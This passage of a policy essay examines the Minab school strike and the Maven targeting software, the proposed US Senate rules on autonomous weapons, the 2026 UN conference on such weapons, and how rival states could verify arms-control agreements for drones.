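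Outsiders know about the software mainly from unnamed officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon investigation. They told reporters that the main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. An analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. Planners entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day.

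The officials also described a rush. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, and Maven had helped cut hours of work on the target lists to several minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why. The Pentagon had cut the command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one. Nobody from such a team reviewed the site, though even that review might not have caught the error.

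Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the function had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was feasible, but not that Maven had malfunctioned.

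| Claim about Minab | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Strong physical evidence, though by late September the government had not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The site had visibly become a school | Strong evidence from satellite images |
| The military's target data were out of date | Officials say so, and the images fit their account |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Unnamed officials say so, but their report is unpublished |
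| Maven's AI made the school a higher priority | Not established |
| AI decided to attack the school | No public evidence |
| A slower review would have saved the school | Plausible, but not established |

The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also says that the available reporting does not establish an independent decision by AI. It cites a Washington Post report from March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets in the campaign. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said people kept the final decision on what to attack and when.

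Maven may only have passed on a false label, in which case the main remedy is a better database. It may have ranked the school highly for reasons that its developers need to find and correct. Or reviewers may have assumed from its tidy output that somebody had already checked the site, in which case they need more time and better training. An investigator could begin to distinguish these explanations using the date of the database entry, the inputs to the ranking, and a log of which images each reviewer opened and for how long. The Pentagon may have these records, but it has published none of them.

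Judging whether an attack was legal requires less information about the software, because an attacker has to verify a target whether the information about it comes from a person or a program. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the United States had committed the war crime of an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission also said that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding.

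The Pentagon's own inquiry began in March. Officials told reporters in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In 1988, by contrast, the Navy published a censored version of Fogarty's report on the Iranian airliner within seven weeks of the shootdown.

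### The Senate committee's framework

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed rules that would create some of the missing evidence. It finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, the annual law on defence policy, on 10 June 2026. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that would require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic". It would also require that people can supervise a system, receive adequate monitoring data from it and stop it. In the same framework, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

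The requirement to record data is fairly clear. Recording the logic is easy for a fixed rule, such as a speed above which an object counts as a missile. For a learned model, a developer could comply by saving the model's score and the software version, which would let investigators repeat the decision but not explain it. If the wording covers targeting software such as Maven, the requirement would help most in a case like Minab, where the reported errors involved ordinary facts such as the age of a database entry.

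The committee would also write into law the Pentagon's existing review process for autonomous weapons, now in Directive 3000.09. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, there would also be a central repository for reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Reports of near misses are valuable because near misses are more common than disasters. If a fault makes a weapon lock on to friendly aircraft 50 times for each one it shoots down, engineers who see the reports may correct it before anyone dies. But crews must be willing to report near misses. In American civil aviation, NASA collects confidential reports so that pilots don't have to confess to the agency that can take away their licences.

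The committee's testing provisions largely follow the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced two days before the committee finished. Like the directive, their bill calls for realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Testers would have to look for unexpected behaviour and check that critical safety features still work after changes. Officials would also have to monitor for changes in a system's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

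The details of the Coons-Reed bill leave some large gaps, though the committee's version may differ:

- An approval would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar variant". If developers update a model every month, a great deal depends on who decides that the 36th version is similar to the first.
- The Pentagon's research chief could temporarily waive the updated legal review for a system going into a real conflict, which is when people are most likely to be harmed by it.
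- Supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks, apparently including Patriot, would remain exempt from the reviews and would also escape the bill's testing criteria.
- A weapon that nobody continuously monitors could also become exempt. The defence secretary would first have to review it, find it safer and more reliable than approved alternatives with continuous supervision, and tell Congress. Any of the defence committees could then block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

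The last of these at least requires the right comparison. But to show that one weapon is safer than another, testers need reliable error rates for both, so they need perhaps twice as many trials.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, would be responsible for testing. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress accepts the cut and also passes the framework, a much smaller office will have to evaluate systems that are harder to test, and it will probably depend more on tests that the developers designed.

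Congress has already enacted a narrower rule on waivers of the directive's senior review, listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, describe the weapon, give the reason, and say how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Congress can then ask questions, but the weapon may already have been in use for a month, and the rule does not require the Pentagon to tell the public.

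The broader framework was not yet law in mid-November 2026. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House passed its own defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. A Senate motion to begin debating that chamber's version failed with 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, and the Senate has not taken the bill up since. Committee staff from the two chambers were negotiating a compromise, which could drop the framework or change it. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, expects the policy bill and the defence spending bill to be settled together.

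Both versions expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed a final bill. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so he could bring the framework back.

### Secrecy and the choice of auditor

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this evidence secret. An enemy that learned that a drone recognises launchers by their raised missiles could raise poles on ordinary lorries as decoys. Even an average error rate is useful to an enemy if it is disclosed alongside the weather conditions in which the weapon performs worst.

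Those reasons for secrecy don't apply to all information. The Pentagon could say when someone last checked the entry for the Minab site, and how many people reviewed it, without helping anyone deceive a sensor. Outsiders also can't compare an attack with the procedures now in force because, according to NDTV, the only public edition of the joint targeting doctrine dates from 2018.

Commands usually investigate their own mistakes because they have the records and the expertise. Cooper, for example, ordered the inquiry into a strike by his own command. Such inquiries can be candid, as Fogarty's was about the crew's errors. But his published report did not reveal that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired. Admiral William Crowe, who had been the most senior American officer at the time, acknowledged this on television four years later.

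Developers are necessary witnesses because they understand the software best, but an unfavorable finding could cost them sales. Outside investigators, such as journalists and United Nations missions, don't have that conflict of interest. They can examine the site and talk to survivors, but they can't order a government to hand over its logs.

The most promising auditors are therefore people with security clearances who don't answer to the command or the supplier. The testing office could audit a weapon before it enters service if the office keeps enough staff. The Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress, could inspect the incident repository and the attack records. It has some experience with weapon software, having traced Patriot's failure at Dhahran in 1991 to the error in the computer's clock.

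Congress could create a standing board to investigate attacks that kill civilians or friendly troops, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air crashes. The NTSB neither runs nor regulates airlines, and it publishes what it thinks caused each crash. A military equivalent would need automatic access to the records and a deadline for a public summary, with secret details in an annex for Congress. Commanders would object that investigators might second-guess decisions made under fire. The board could reduce that problem by confining itself to causes and leaving punishment to the courts.

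Auditors can look for errors before a disaster occurs by checking a random sample of attacks. Suppose they pick 100 of a campaign's 1,000 attacks and check each one against evidence that the software did not use. If 30 of the 1,000 struck the wrong target, the sample would have only about a 4 per cent chance of including none of them. The auditors have to choose the sample themselves, because a command that chose it could leave out the attacks it was least sure about.

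## What have states agreed, and could rivals trust an agreement?

Audits can help a government control its own weapons, but a rival learns little from them unless the two sides have agreed on rules and a way to check compliance. States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties, but they have not agreed on any binding ones.

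### The November 2026 conference

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years. Human Rights Watch reported that at the 2021 conference, Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most to stop the majority from opening treaty negotiations. The next conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

Governments and campaigners had very different plans. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on a rule book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) describes several other plans, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes the campaigners' plan.

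| Who proposed it | Time allowed | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners | One year | A binding protocol |
| The conference's chair | Two years | A binding protocol |
| Britain, France and Germany | Not reported | An instrument whose legal status stays open |
| The United States | Five years | A non-binding agreement |
| *What the conference adopted* | Two years | An instrument whose legal status stays open |

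Anews reports that the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form it should take. Some governments objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The result could therefore be a treaty protocol or non-binding guidelines.

Every decision needs consensus, so a single government can block it. On the first day, Russia refused to adopt the agenda unless observers spoke only at the end of the session, a demand no other state supported, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Russia's procedural objections later forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate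 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

Published counts of supporters vary because they measure different things. According to a Reuters report in the Express Tribune, around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states that support a binding instrument and about a dozen that oppose one. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but a state can support negotiations without wanting a binding result. Ukraine has strong military reasons to want these weapons, yet it was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian.

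Supporters could take the subject to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, or negotiate among themselves, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would get a stronger text sooner, but the main producers of autonomous weapons would probably stay out. Russia calls other forums counterproductive. South Africa, which wants a treaty, also warned in September against moving the talks.

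### What the experts had already agreed

The conference began from a set of "elements" that the expert group had adopted by consensus on 4 September. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, outlined them a week later, according to an automatic transcript (the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The elements include a description of the weapons, a statement that humanitarian law applies to them, and some prohibitions. They also call for control and human judgement, risk reduction throughout a weapon's life, and accountability measures. Italy's delegate said people may exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly, which seems to allow for limits that a commander sets before activation.

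The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) called on states to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Weapons were not to change their mission significantly, for example by learning during an attack, without human intervention. People had to be able to deactivate the weapons in time, or the weapons had to be able to disable themselves.

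France's delegate listed several subjects missing from the final version, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission and legal reviews of modified systems. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how people should exercise control. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites diplomats who attributed late changes and deletions to the United States and Russia.

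The lack of a rule on modified systems matters because an army may update a weapon's software every month. The American delegate told the September meeting that the group had run out of time on this question and should return to it.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would ban some weapons that select their own targets and restrict the rest. The ban would cover unpredictable weapons and those that target people, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). For other weapons, the treaty would limit the types of target and the area, duration, scale and situations of use.

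The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supplied wording under which states could not develop or use an autonomous weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers, or one whose target profile represents a person. They could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but may have returned to ordinary service and become a protected object by the time the weapon finds it. A tank's status rarely changes in this way.

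Under these rules, Phalanx guns could still shoot at missiles, and a Harpy could still dive on a radar even if the explosion killed the radar's crew. The quadcopters that reportedly hunted soldiers near Bakhmut would be illegal. A weapon that searched for rifles would be a harder case, because a rifle is an object but on a battlefield someone is usually carrying it. The ICRC's wording on target profiles is probably broad enough to cover such a weapon.

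The ICRC wants to bar autonomous weapons from targeting people mainly because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. This is persuasive, because a soldier may surrender with a gesture that a sensor misreads. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons. A treaty wouldn't bind criminals, but it could reduce the number of factories making weapons they could buy.

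The ICRC cites a precedent in the convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before those weapons had spread. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, while an army under heavy jamming would find it much harder to give up autonomy.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia, the United States and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. India and Turkey share the US preference for something closer to guidelines, according to Le Poidevin. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

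This argument has considerable merit. Indiscriminate attacks are already illegal whatever the weapon, so a treaty that only repeated that ban would achieve little. A stricter treaty might ban a weapon that would have spared civilians, and diplomats can't easily revise a treaty when the technology improves.

The ICRC replies that existing law does not deal adequately with the specific risks of these weapons, and that civilians have not fared better in the most technologically advanced recent wars. But people chose most of the targets in those wars, so this doesn't show that autonomy makes harm more likely. A better argument for new rules is that existing law, like the phrase "meaningful human control", sets no fixed limits on area or time, and a rule with such limits would make violations easier to recognise.

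Opponents also argue that new rules would bind only those who obey them. IBTimes UK quotes the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, warning against "quoting laws to men with swords", though he was not speaking specifically about autonomous weapons. Recent withdrawals from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines give the argument some support. ThePrint mentions that European countries have left the treaty because of Russian threats. Five states that border Russia have done so, and Russia had never joined.

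A government will want some way to check that its rival is complying with a rule if following that rule alone could put it at a military disadvantage. For example, an army that gave up drones that attack soldiers without a radio link could lose ground to an enemy that kept them. Checking matters less for a ban on weapons whose effects an army can't predict, because it loses little by giving up a weapon that also endangers its own troops.

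### Commitments short of a treaty

In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test their systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia and China had not. The declaration has no inspections or penalties, so it mainly helps spread good practices among armed forces that want to adopt them.

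Support for such promises has since weakened. At a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a set of 20 principles on subjects such as human responsibility and testing. The United States and China both declined, although the United States had endorsed the text of the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries stay free.

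One of the most valuable commitments came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define human control, so the statement leaves open how far software may shape the warnings and options a leader receives. It does not legally bind their successors, and neither side can inspect the other's command system. Still, it is easier to believe than most promises, because leaders have their own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war.

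### When one setting removes the human

During the Cold War, the superpowers could count each other's missile silos from space, because a silo is large and takes months to build. With an autonomous weapon, the feature an agreement forbids may be a single setting. A drone could wait for an operator's approval on the day of an inspection and attack without it the next day, with no change to its camera, engine or warhead.

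Suppose a treaty requires human approval of every attack, and inspectors examine 20 of a country's 1,000 drones at random. If 100 of the drones carry forbidden software, the inspectors have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. That would be a good result for an inspection of warheads, but the country can load the forbidden software onto all 1,000 drones the night after the inspectors leave.

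Letting a rival read the code wouldn't solve this problem, and it would show the rival how to deceive the weapon. Inspectors could instead compute a hash, a short code derived from the software, to confirm that a drone carried an approved version without reading it. They would still have to trust whoever approved that version, and the drone's owner could replace the software later. Banning powerful computers on drones would work little better, because suitable ones are cheap.

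A drone's wreckage can indicate that nobody approved its attack, as the missing antennas did in Zaporizhzhia. Even if the drone had a working radio, the wreckage can't prove that a person approved the attack, because the drone may still have chosen the target itself.

### What could a rival check?

Rivals can avoid much of this difficulty by agreeing on rules that don't depend on the software. For instance, they could keep all armed drones at least 20 kilometres from a border, whether a person or a program flies them.

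| Subject of the rule | How a rival could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Satellites count ships, aircraft and large launchers | Small drones in warehouses or ordinary lorries |
| Places | Radar and patrols detect armed drones in a closed zone | Drones waiting just outside it |
| Exercises | The host gives notice and invites observers | How the software would behave in a real attack |
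| Records | After an incident, investigators compare the log with codes that a neutral country already holds | Anything the weapon did not record |
| Conduct | Crews see whether a machine keeps its distance and answers signals | Whether a person or a program is responsible for that conduct |

Limits on numbers suit large uncrewed ships better than small drones, which are easier to hide. In its 2025 raid on Russian airfields, Ukraine launched drones from lorries that looked like any others.

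A government that has been told in advance about its neighbour's drone exercises is less likely to fear a surprise attack and strike first. Russia and its neighbours agreed in the Vienna Document, which covers Europe, to announce exercises of 9,000 or more troops at least 42 days ahead. But the document exempts drills held without warning to the troops involved, and Russia used that exemption for some very large drills. A similar rule for drones would need a narrower exemption.

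Rules on how autonomous weapons behave are the most promising subject for an agreement, because they depend least on details that rivals keep hidden. A captain whose ship meets an armed drone mainly needs to know that it will keep its distance, and has less need to know what kind of program controls it.

### Lessons from the Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships used to harass each other at close range. In May 1967, an American destroyer scraped against Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. In 1972, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their ships to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions, and stop simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. It also required the two navies to report collisions to each other and meet every year to review complaints.

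The agreement did not limit the number of ships. It needed no inspectors because the crews could see who broke the rules. Dangerous encounters became less frequent, but in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea during a dispute over the right of passage.

*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed a version of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement for autonomous systems. This would have to be a new agreement because the 1972 text defines ships and aircraft as crewed. Uncrewed craft could identify themselves with markings or a broadcast signal. They would keep a minimum distance from the other side's craft and would not lock targeting radar on to them. Programmers would have to build some of these rules into the software, because two machines can finish a fight before an officer can contact the other side.

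Both sides would benefit from this proposal even if they distrust each other, and neither would have to reveal how its software recognises targets. But they would reveal the agreed distances, and a hostile captain could exploit these by staying just outside them. The agreement also wouldn't protect civilians in a war, since it covers only encounters between forces still at peace. It can't restrain a government that wants dangerous encounters because they frighten its rival.

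### How the agreement would handle one shootdown

Countries A and B both patrol a disputed stretch of sea. A has uncrewed ships that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. One night, a patrol plane from B with five people on board descends to look at a fishing boat. The software on one of A's ships mistakes it for a missile and shoots it down. An incidents agreement could require these steps:

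1. Within seconds, the ship broadcasts an agreed signal that it has fired, and loses its permission to fire again. On receiving the signal, the other uncrewed craft of both countries turn away until they are 30 kilometres apart.
2. Within ten minutes, A's duty officer calls his counterpart in B. If he knows that nobody ordered the attack, he says so. If he doesn't know yet, he says that instead.
3. Within an hour, A lets B's rescuers into the area and turns off automatic fire on every ship with the same software. Crewed ships take over their defence.
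4. Within two days, A hands over the ship's log. B compares it with codes that the ship had been sending to a neutral country, to check that nobody has altered it.
5. Within a month, officers from both sides meet. A explains the cause and what it has changed, and compensates the families.

The telephone call does little to reassure B that the attack was a mistake. Suppose B at first sees a 30 per cent chance that it was deliberate. A would apologise 95 per cent of the time after a mistake, but also 90 per cent of the time after a deliberate attack, because lying is easy. The apology therefore lowers B's estimate only to about 29 per cent. Pulling the ships back is stronger evidence. If A would do that 90 per cent of the time after a mistake but only 20 per cent of the time after a deliberate attack, it lowers B's estimate from 30 per cent to about 9 per cent.

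Several things could still go wrong. B might not answer the call, just as China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A might withhold part of the log to avoid revealing what its radar can do. If the pause in automatic fire were long, B could provoke an incident with a decoy and then attack during the pause, so A would probably insist on a pause of a few hours and on keeping enough crewed ships nearby.

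Five people would still be dead, and B's government might face demands for revenge whatever the logs showed. But if A refused to pull back or to produce any record, B would have good reason to doubt that the shootdown was an accident.
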